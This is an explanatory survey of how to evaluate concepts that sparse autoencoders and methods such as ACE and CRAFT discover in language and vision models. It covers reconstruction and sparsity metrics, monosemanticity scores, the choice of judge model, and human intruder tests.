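# How to judge whether automatically discovered concepts in language and vision models are real

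## What it means for a discovered concept to be real

A neural network processes an image or text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. Concept discovery means finding recurring patterns in a trained model's activations without using labels that specify what to find. One pattern might be active whenever a photograph contains a car wheel, another whenever a text switches to Arabic. Such a pattern is only a candidate concept until someone has tested it.

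Looking for concepts in single neurons, the obvious place to start, often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If this is right, finding concepts requires searching for those combinations.

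People can also choose concepts themselves, supply labelled examples, and test how much each concept matters to the model. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may fail to think of the right concepts. Automatic discovery avoids that problem, but because it doesn't start from labelled examples, there are no labels to check the results against.

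### Two ways to discover concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues proposed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), a method that takes a trained image classifier and a set of photographs from one class, such as police vans. They ran it on Inception-V3, a widely used classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. ACE divides each of 50 photographs three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the classifier and records the activations at one late layer. A clustering algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 groups, treating segments with nearby activations as similar. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each group and discards groups that are very small or come from only a few photographs. Each remaining group is a candidate concept.

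ACE's last step is to rank the concepts using TCAV, a score that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. TCAV shifts the activations of the class's images slightly towards those of the concept's examples and measures the fraction of images for which the classifier's score for the class goes up. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked high. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked through.

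ACE depends on cutting an image into pieces that mean something on their own, which is harder to do with text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the activations directly, so researchers use it on language and vision models alike. It is a small network that they train on the activations of a large one. Write $x$ for the activations at one layer on one input, a vector of $n$ numbers. The SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

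$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

The encoder's output $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one for each latent, and $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ on this input. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which switches those latents off. The decoder builds $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$, by starting from a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ and adding the direction $d_j$ of each active latent, scaled by $z_j$. The directions are the columns of the weight table $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than activations. For example, Bricken and colleagues concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

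Training adjusts all these weights and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' strengths and $\lambda$ is a number the researcher picks. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that a high $\lambda$ leaves few latents active but loses information, while a low one gives accurate reconstructions that are harder to interpret. Researchers usually also fix the length of every direction at one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer variants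 drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each input.

This loss has no term for meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the premise behind training with it, which is that directions that reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely will match the model's actual features.

### Why there is no answer key

Checking that premise directly would require a list of the model's features, which nobody has. Researchers can read every weight of an open model, but they have no procedure for turning the weights into a list of concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give this as the reason the field optimises reconstruction and sparsity instead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that for language models, researchers cannot fully observe either the set of concepts or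 the relation between concepts and latents. Even a complete list of concepts would not show which latent should represent which concept.

The loss does not settle the matter either, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. One SAE has six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and describes a blue square with two of them. Another has nine, one for every combination, and needs only the "blue square" latent. If the colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles, and a blue square is their sum, both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly. The penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ for the first and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the second, so training favours the nine combinations, although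 six factors generated the data. In the extreme case, the SAE would be a lookup table. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything without explaining anything.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. On the language model Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared about 30% of their latents.

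Researchers differ on how much it matters when two training runs of a sparse autoencoder find different latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts. Nobody can measure recovery without having the true concepts, but if two runs disagree badly, recovery must be poor as well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, are less concerned by disagreement. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie along curved shapes in the activations, and different sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, similarly found that latents that almost never reappeared in other runs still spanned, as a group, a region of activation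 space that did reappear. I think the two positions are compatible only if one stops treating individual latents as the thing to recover in such cases.

There may be no single correct list of a model's concepts. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they are unsure whether such a set exists. They broke a latent for "Einstein" into pieces for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If "real" means "on the one correct list", we have no way to test whether a concept is real, and the question may have no answer, but we can test several narrower claims.

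### Four claims about one latent

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, has a page for a latent from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The latent is active on 0.013% of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. GPT-3.5 described it as "mentions of physical units of measurement", while GPT-4o mini described it as references to the word "units" in connection with measurement or quantity. These are different hypotheses, because "kilogram" fits the first but not the second. Someone who calls this latent a real "units of measurement" concept could mean any of four things.

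Calling a discovered concept real could mean that its examples share something people recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues split this into meaningfulness (different people attach similar meanings to an example) and coherency (the examples resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts), and tested both with human participants. A latent said to represent units of measurement fails by this standard if readers who see its examples without a description cannot agree on what links them. It also fails if its strongest examples are all like "40 kilograms" but its weaker ones are apartment units and army units. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons appear to represent a single concept at their highest activations but a mixture at lower ones.

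A latent can pass that test and still track the concept badly. Second, then, the person might mean that the latent corresponds to a factor in the data. Bricken and colleagues break this into specificity (when the latent is active, the factor is usually there) and sensitivity (when the factor is there, the latent is usually active). Their latent for Arabic script is specific but not fully sensitive. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. However, the latent was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active.

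The units latent's sensitivity looks doubtful. If units of measurement made up 0.2% of tokens (an invented figure), a latent active on 0.013% of tokens could cover at most 6.5% of them. The latent might also be responding to something that often appears with units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about images, where a latent can correlate with an attribute because of the background. In text, the confound is probably digits. If the latent fires on "Chapter 12" but not on "several miles", it detects numbers rather than units, even if it scores well on recipes.

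The third claim is that the latent reflects what the model learned, rather than the data or the discovery method. Activations carry patterns from the input whether or not the model has learned anything about them. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the result. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", and others they could not interpret. It therefore matters which of the two descriptions is right. If the units latent fires only on the word "units", a scrambled network might well produce the same latent, and finding it there would refute the claim. A scrambled network would be less likely to produce a latent that groups kilograms, miles and hours.

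The discovery method can itself produce a concept, as with the blue square. A latent for "number followed by a unit" could arise because the sparsity penalty favours combining the two, even if the model represents them separately. Finding the same latent in another run is slight evidence that it is real. Bricken and colleagues found a close counterpart of their Arabic latent in a second model (correlation 0.91). But both models were trained on the same dataset, so the match is evidence that the latent wasn't an accident of one run, and much weaker evidence that it wasn't an effect of the data.

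Finally, the person may mean that the model's behaviour depends on the latent. Standard SAE training uses only the activations at one layer, so effects on the output are separate evidence. Neuronpedia compares the latent's direction with the model's output vocabulary and lists the tokens that the direction favours most. Tokens near the top include " units", " unit" and the fragment "imet", which could be the middle of "centimeter", but also "mate" and "rity". This list is a prediction of the latent's effect on the output, and Bricken and colleagues note that it can overstate that effect, for instance when the latent is active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely.

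The direct test is to set the latent to zero and have the model continue a text such as "The bridge is 300". If the probabilities of "meters" and "feet" don't change, the claim is false for this latent. If the probabilities of all other next words change just as much, the latent matters but the label is wrong. Neither result would show that GPT-2 doesn't represent units, because another latent may do so. Neuronpedia lists one at layer 8 with nearly the same description, and the tokens it promotes most include "hr", "sq", "£" and "month".

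A concept can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Asphalt appears in nearly every police van photograph and its patches look alike, so it does well on the first two claims, but the classifier gives it little weight. The basketball jerseys pass the fourth, though nobody would define basketball by them. ACE also returned a few groups that looked incoherent to people. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the method may have erred, or that patches the network treats as similar do not always look similar to people. If the second explanation is right, such a group fails the first claim but could still pass the third.

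### Inspecting and measuring

Whether evidence is qualitative or quantitative is a separate question from whether a human or a machine produced it. In the work by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, using a rubric for how confident, consistent and specific an explanation was. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength across 162 features and neurons. The median neuron got 0 and the median feature range got 12, where anything above 8 struck the researchers as quite interpretable. These scores are quantitative, but human judgement went into every part of them. The two descriptions on Neuronpedia are qualitative and contain no numbers, although machines wrote them. Klotz and colleagues use both human judgement and a machine, with a program that computes a score by comparing latents with labels that people have attached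 to images.

Turning a judgement into a score forces the evaluator to fix the sample and the rules beforehand and makes two methods comparable, but the score still depends on a judge. According to Zhang and Wang, when a language model writes and tests the descriptions, the evidence depends on how fine-grained the concept is, which data the test uses, which model explains and which model judges. For example, both descriptions of the units latent are roughly right if the concept is simply "measurement", but at most one is right if the question is whether the latent responds to physical units or to the word "units".

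Bricken and colleagues had hoped for a single number to guide their work, as a model's error on unseen data does elsewhere in machine learning. They tried a measure based on information theory, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them. They ended up combining manual inspection, the share of tokens on which each feature fires, the reconstruction error, and toy models where they knew the right answer.

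## Scores that need no labels: reconstruction, sparsity and similarity of examples

The easiest scores to compute for a new dictionary measure how well it reproduces the model's activations and how many latents it uses to do so. They require only the model, some inputs and the dictionary. Other scores measure whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other, and these also require a second model to judge the resemblance.

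### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. For $N$ inputs with activations $x_i$, reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$ and average activation $\bar{x}$, it is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and a dictionary that always returns the average activation gives 0. The formula treats all variation alike, so relying on it means assuming that the parts of the activations that vary most matter most. But a direction with little variance can still change the model's output.

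Loss recovered tests this by running the model on the reconstructions. A language model's cross-entropy loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen and colleagues measure this loss three times: with the model untouched ($H_{\text{orig}}$), with reconstructions in place of one layer's activations ($H^*$), and with zeros in their place ($H_0$). Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

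A score of 1 means that the reconstructions do not increase the loss, and 0 means that they are no better than zeros. Zeros are a very weak baseline, since wiping out a layer usually ruins the model's predictions. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.35 with the reconstructions and 10 with zeros (invented figures). Loss recovered is then 0.95, even though a rise of 0.35 in the loss means that the probability of the correct next token has typically fallen by about 30%. Karvonen and colleagues also report the KL divergence, which compares all the next-token probabilities before and after the swap and so detects changes that don't affect the correct token's probability.

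Sparsity is simpler to measure. L0 is the average number of active latents per input:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\{\, j : z_{ij} > 0 \,\}\right|$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the strength of latent $j$ on input $i$. Treating a low L0 as good assumes that only a few concepts are present in each input, and that the description with the fewest parts is the right one.

Neither explained variance nor L0 means much alone. A dictionary with two latents per neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, reconstructs the activations exactly but explains nothing. A dictionary whose latents never fire has a perfect L0 of 0. Reconstruction improves as more latents are allowed to be active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and varied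 this number. Explained variance was 31% with one active latent per image, 67% with 20 and 75% with 50. Only the sparsity setting changed, so comparing two methods by explained variance can mislead when their L0 differs.

Evaluators therefore train each method at several sparsity levels and plot reconstruction against L0. A method does better if its curve is higher at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200 and training baselines the same way, because many other scores also change with sparsity. They call the curve necessary but not sufficient, partly because of the Matryoshka SAE. This variant has nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on. Its curve is slightly worse than those of its closest competitors, but it does better on most tests of whether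 latents pick out separate concepts.

### Two features that always fire together

A small example shows how a wrong dictionary can win on this curve. Suppose that a model represents "beak" along the direction $(1,0)$ and "feathers" along $(0,1)$. In the evaluator's photographs the two features either fire together at equal strength $s$ or don't fire at all, so every activation is $(s,s)$ or $(0,0)$. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. Now take a dictionary with a single latent along $(1,1)$, which becomes $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$ when scaled to length one. At strength $\sqrt{2}\,s$ it produces

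$$\sqrt{2}\,s \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (s, s)$$

The reconstruction is perfect, and wherever the features fire, L0 is 1 instead of 2. But the cosine between this latent and each true feature (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) is only

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{2} \cdot 1} \approx 0.71$$

The wrong dictionary's latent points halfway between the two features and matches neither. If the evaluator compares the dictionaries at an equal L0 of 1, the correct one also scores lower on explained variance, because with only one latent active it can reproduce at most half the variation.

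The combined latent would still score well if a few photographs had only one of the two features. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 48 have both features, one has only a beak, one has only feathers, and 50 have neither, and that each feature present has strength 1. The combined latent reconstructs the beak-only photograph, $(1,0)$, as $(0.5, 0.5)$, a squared error of 0.5, and makes an equal error on the feathers-only photograph. The total variation is about 50, so explained variance is still 0.98. On the 50 photographs with any feature, L0 averages 1 for the combined latent and 1.96 for the correct pair. On a plot of explained variance against L0, losing 2% of the variance to roughly halve L0 looks like a good trade-off.

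Klotz and colleagues call this failure "feature composition", in which concepts that occur together merge into one latent. It can also occur in more than two dimensions. In artificial tests with many known features, dictionaries can likewise reconstruct well while recovering few of them.

### Whether the examples resemble each other

Reconstruction scores describe the dictionary as a whole, whereas an evaluator usually wants to know about individual latents. The monosemanticity score that Pach and colleagues propose for vision rates one latent at a time ("monosemantic" means responding to a single concept). A separate vision model, the judge, turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images the judge treats as similar. Write $s_{nm}$ for the cosine between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, and $\tilde{a}_n$ for the latent's strength on image $n$, rescaled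 so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The score weights each pair of images by the product of their activations of the latent. Suppose two koala images have activations of 1 and 0.8, and a car image has 0.1. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car, the score is $(0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008)/0.98 \approx 0.75$. Without the car it would be 0.9, and the drop is small because the car activates the latent only weakly.

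DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, was used to compare the images. Latents that scored about 0.9 fired on close-ups of koalas or on hockey. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored below 0.02, while the best latent in an SAE with no more latents than the layer has neurons scored 0.82.

That contrast probably exaggerates how mixed the neurons are. In the appendix to the April 2025 version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the neurons' scores average 0.0135 with a standard deviation below 0.0005, so the score hardly distinguishes one neuron from another. The rescaling is a likely reason, because a neuron is rarely at its minimum and nearly every image therefore gets some weight. The score then ends up close to the similarity of two random images, however coherent the neuron's strongest examples are. A latent that is off for most images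 gives those images no weight. If so, sparsity itself raises the score. Consistent with this, the average in the same appendix falls from 0.37 with one active latent per image to 0.07 with fifty.

The score also seems to reward narrow concepts. In the same appendix, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plant and animal species. The first three latents, which had to cover all the photographs by themselves, averaged 0.06, while the last and largest group averaged 0.24 and responded to more closely related species. Photographs of plants look less alike than photographs of one kind of orchid, so "plant" can score lower even though it is a good concept.

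Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement in 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 strongest images for two neurons or latents and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The majority of three participants agreed with the score 82.8% of the time, but this average gives equal weight to small and large differences in score. Agreement was 56.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Most latents in one dictionary have fairly low scores, so the scores of two picked at random will usually be close, and agreement on such pairs should be well below 82.8%.

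### The choice of judge

In the April 2025 version, replacing DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model as the judge raises the average score for the same neurons from 0.0135 to 0.48. The average for SAE latents at the last layer rises from 0.16 to 0.59. A score of 0.5 is therefore high with DINOv2 but near the low end with CLIP. The ordering changed less than the values did, and the two judges matched the human participants' judgments about equally often.

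A bigger change of judge can reverse the ordering. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) scored five image classifiers that discover their own concepts, using two measures of how many meanings a concept mixes. In the first, a vision-language model describes the image regions behind a concept's 15 strongest examples in short phrases, and more varied phrases give a higher score. In the second, DINOv2 embeds the regions and a clustering algorithm checks whether they fall into clearly separate groups. Clustering can distinguish a latent for phones and rulers from a latent for one loosely defined thing, even if both have the same average similarity.

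Two Matryoshka models, CFM and MSAE, were among the most mixed of the five by the phrase-based measure but the least mixed by the DINOv2 measure. Alshami and colleagues trust the DINOv2 result because it fits earlier user studies and because the DINOv2 measure correlated somewhat more strongly with human judgements in their own study. The Matryoshka models also kept their advantage when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with two other vision models.

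Those two substitutes were an older DINO model and a version of CLIP, which makes the check weaker for CFM than it sounds. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP features that are first smoothed so that regions with similar DINO features get similar values. Every vision model used to evaluate CFM is therefore related to one used to build it. This can't fully explain CFM's results, since MSAE did well without the DINO smoothing, but an evaluation with an unrelated model would be more convincing.

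The beak-and-feathers latent fires on the same photographs as separate "beak" and "feathers" latents would, and in the same proportions. After rescaling, all three get exactly the same monosemanticity score whichever judge is used, so the score can't reveal that the first latent combines two concepts.

### Purity and separation

Some methods attach a set of written concepts to each class, such as "striped wings" for a species of bird, and evaluators can then compare the phrases themselves. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use two scores that they credit to Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*. CLIP's text encoder embeds every phrase and every class name. With $\mu_k$ for the average embedding of the phrases for class $k$, $t_k$ for the embedding of its name, and $C$ for the number of classes,

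$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{k=1}^{C} \cos(\mu_k, t_k)$$

$$\text{separation} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)} \sum_{k<l} \bigl(1 - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_l)\bigr)$$

Purity is high when a class's concepts are close to its name, and separation is high when different classes have different concepts. (Alshami and colleagues use "purity" for an unrelated score that requires human labels.)

Cagliyan and colleagues compared their own method, CaBM, with VLG-CBM and Liu and colleagues' HybridCBM on photographs of 200 bird species. CaBM extracts phrases from machine-written captions, while VLG-CBM starts from concepts that a language model proposed. The team also asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase was associated with its class.

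| Method | Purity | Separation | Share of phrases GPT-3.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| HybridCBM | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| CaBM | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

HybridCBM has by far the highest separation and the lowest values in the other two columns. This is partly because its training pushes concepts apart, so the separation score partly reflects that training objective. High separation may not be desirable for birds, since two species of sparrow share most of their visible features and an accurate concept set would reflect that.

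A concept set can get a perfect purity score of 1 just by repeating the class name. Both scores also depend entirely on the similarity the text encoder assigns to phrases. Neither uses an image or an activation, so a set of phrases that is false of every photograph could score well.

### Where these scores help

Reconstruction scores are good at catching failed training. If explained variance is 67%, the dictionary misses a third of the variation, along with any concepts the model keeps there. Counting how often each latent fires reveals dead latents, which never fire, and very dense ones, which tend to be hard to interpret. Dead latents may also distort other scores. Karvonen and colleagues first found that the standard type of SAE suffered relatively little from absorption, in which a general latent stays off where a more specific one fires (a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short",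 for example). After they improved the training, the same type suffered the most, and they now think the earlier result looked better than it should have because many latents were dead.

The scores are also useful for comparing training runs on the same model at equal L0, provided the judge stays the same. A run that reconstructs much worse than others at the same sparsity probably went wrong. Comparing scores across different models is less safe, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their metrics are not meant for it.

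These scores support only part of the first of the four claims about a concept, that people recognise something common in its examples. A high monosemanticity score is evidence that the examples look alike, but people may still disagree about what they have in common. None of the scores tests whether the latent tracks a factor in the data, which includes checking for inputs where the factor is present but the latent stays off. The scores also don't separate what the model learned from what the data or the method contributed. Klotz and colleagues found that the monosemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

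Loss recovered comes closest to testing the fourth claim, because it depends on the model's behaviour, but it tests all the latents at once. In the beak-and-feathers example, both dictionaries give the model identical activations, so both have a loss recovered of exactly 1.

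## Inspecting examples and testing what people see in them

An evaluator can show people a latent's examples to find out whether they see something the examples have in common. Nearly every evaluation starts with researchers looking through some latents themselves. But people are very good at finding patterns, so their conclusions depend heavily on which latents and examples they look at.

### Choosing what to look at

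A typical figure shows a few latents, each with the ten or twenty inputs that activate it most strongly. If the researchers picked the latents, readers can't tell whether the rest of the dictionary looks as good. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the latents they studied in most detail. They chose the one for Arabic script, for example, because a simple program can recognise Arabic characters, whereas text about fantasy games would be much harder to detect that way. They scored a random sample to support their claims about the typical latent. A sound procedure is to fix the number of latents beforehand, draw them at random from those that fire at all, and report every one, including those that nobody could interpret.

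The strongest examples are also a poor sample of what a latent does. The "units of measurement" latent on Neuronpedia is active on 0.013% of tokens, so in a corpus of ten million tokens it would be active about 1,300 times, and the 20 strongest examples would be 1.5% of these. Weaker activations can be very different from the strongest ones. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Someone who saw only the top-activating examples would probably conclude that the latent responds only to Arabic.

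The remedy is to sample across the whole range of strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the latent's maximum into 11 evenly spaced intervals and sampled from each. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, used deciles, ten groups with equal numbers of examples. Suppose a latent has a maximum strength of 10 and 90% of its activations are below 2. Nine of the ten deciles then lie below 2, while most of the evenly spaced intervals lie above it.

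Deciles therefore show what the latent usually responds to, while even spacing shows more of what it responds to strongly. Bricken and colleagues consider strong activations more important to get right because they change the model's predictions more. They also found that weak activations fitted their interpretations less well. One reason they suggest is that a latent's direction may differ slightly from the one they hoped to find. In that case, the concept is roughly right but the latent detects it imprecisely.

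### One neuron, several corpora

Sampling examples across activation strengths doesn't help if all the text is of one kind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, first from one corpus and then from others. A neuron that seemed to represent one simple concept in one corpus could seem to represent a different one in another. A researcher who used only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt the first interpretation.

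The illusion also affected linear combinations of neuron activations. Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has a direction that defines such a combination, so replacing neurons with latents doesn't by itself remove the problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrowness of ordinary corpora. If similar sentences have similar activations, the activations from each corpus form clumps, and the sentences furthest along any direction will often come from the same clump. Suppose the sentences furthest along one neuron's direction are about recipes in a corpus of magazine articles and about battles in a corpus of history books. The neuron would look like a recipe detector to a researcher using the first corpus and a battle detector to a researcher using the second.

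A mixed corpus makes this less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote particular next tokens, used the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets. Each set of top-activating examples came from at least two of those datasets, though that is a low bar. The researchers acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose as opposed to code. If clumps are the cause, the strongest examples along a random direction should look alike too. Evaluators can therefore also mix in examples from random directions, without telling the judges which are which, and check whether the latents do better.

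### Scoring examples by hand

The rubric that Bricken and colleagues used shows how much an inspection can take into account. The researcher who applied it first formed an interpretation from examples at all strengths and from the tokens that the unit makes more likely as the next word. He then gave points for the following:

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
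| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted next tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effect is clearly different in size from that of the others | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 because the fourth item applies only when the third gets less than full marks. Without any points for the promoted tokens, the highest possible total is 11. The median feature range scored 12, so at least half of the ranges got some credit for their apparent effect on the model's output as well as for their examples. Because it scores both, the rubric tests more than whether examples look alike, but a total may not show which kind of evidence was weak.

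Only one person judged the features and neurons, so we can't tell whether someone else would have interpreted them the same way. He scored them without knowing which were which, but this may not have helped much, since the median neuron scored 0 and the two must often have been easy to tell apart.

### Finding the intruder

An intruder test has right and wrong answers, whereas a rubric collects opinions. The judge sees several examples of a concept and one that doesn't belong, and has to pick the odd one out. If the concept's examples have nothing in common, the judge can only guess. Researchers first used the test on the word lists that topic models produce.

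Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants sets of six images. After four practice questions, each participant answered 15 questions about concepts that ACE had discovered and 15 about concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants answered 99% of the questions correctly for the discovered concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones. Guessing would have given 17%.

The result shows that the ACE concepts in the questionnaire were not random collections of image segments. It does not show that they are better than human ones, because the scores differ by only 0.3 of a question out of 15 and both are close to the maximum. With this ceiling effect, where nearly everyone answers nearly everything correctly, the test can't distinguish good concepts from excellent ones.

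Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used a harder test in *CRAFT*. Their discovery method, also called CRAFT, takes crops of images from one class and approximates their activations as weighted sums of a few directions, with no negative weights. Participants saw five crops and tried to pick out the intruder, which came from another concept of the same class. Among crops of chainsaw engines, for example, the intruder might be a chainsaw blade. The 36 machine learning experts found it 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

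These scores don't mean that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent than ACE's, because the questions were different. ACE itself scored much lower on a harder task in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), where 58 participants saw one concept highlighted in an image and tried to match it to one of five candidate concepts from the same class. They chose correctly 58% of the time for ACE, 34% for MCD (another discovery method) and 72% for ConEx, the researchers' own method. The harder task may not explain the whole drop from 99%, because the classifier also differed from the one in the original ACE study.

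The choice of intruder also determines what a correct answer means. Suppose the examples for the units latent are "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "60 mg" and "40 min". Any judge can spot "the dog was walking" as the intruder, whether they think the latent is about units, quantities or just digits. If the intruder is "Chapter 12", digits no longer help, and judges have to notice the units. If it is "40 chairs", they have to distinguish units from other things people count.

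Harder intruders are not always better. The Arabic latent does not activate on some Arabic text, so an evaluator looking for difficult intruders could easily pick an Arabic sentence, which no judge could be expected to spot. The low score would reflect the Arabic text that the latent misses, even though the examples that activate it belong together. Scores for easy and hard intruders are therefore worth reporting separately.

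CRAFT has a related problem in its comparison of broad concepts with narrower ones. It can split a concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops that activate it most and repeating the analysis at an earlier layer. Intruder scores were higher for sub-concepts, at 75% for experts and 67% for laypeople, although the rise for experts could easily be chance ($p = 0.18$). In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and about three quarters of their answers favoured the sub-concept. This doesn't show that the broader concept is worse, because a crop will usually look more like the members of a narrower group. For example, "dog" is a good concept even if a photograph of a poodle fits better among other poodles.

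### Intruders in text

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to sparse autoencoders for language models. Each question has four 32-token excerpts that activate the latent and one, the intruder, that doesn't. The four come from the same decile of activation strength, and the intruder comes from text that activates other latents. The judge sees marks around the tokens on which the latent is active, or around random tokens in the intruder. This probably makes some intruders easier to find, because a mark on a comma or on "of" looks out of place when all the others are on units of measurement.

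The two researchers judged the excerpts themselves. On 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, they found the intruder 64% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They were right 78% of the time for the strongest activations, and less often for weaker ones, though still clearly more often than chance. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven.

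The judges were the researchers themselves, who had more practice than most people at reading a latent's examples. They could also learn from earlier questions about the same latent, though they mixed the latents at random to try to limit this. Outsiders might well score lower, as the laypeople in the CRAFT study did.

Two judges' scores also had a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents. Each latent had only three to five questions, so its score would vary a lot by chance, and a correlation this high is hard to explain unless both judges answered the same questions. If they did, the correlation partly reflects both judges finding the same questions easy, and is weaker evidence that a latent would get the same score with new examples.

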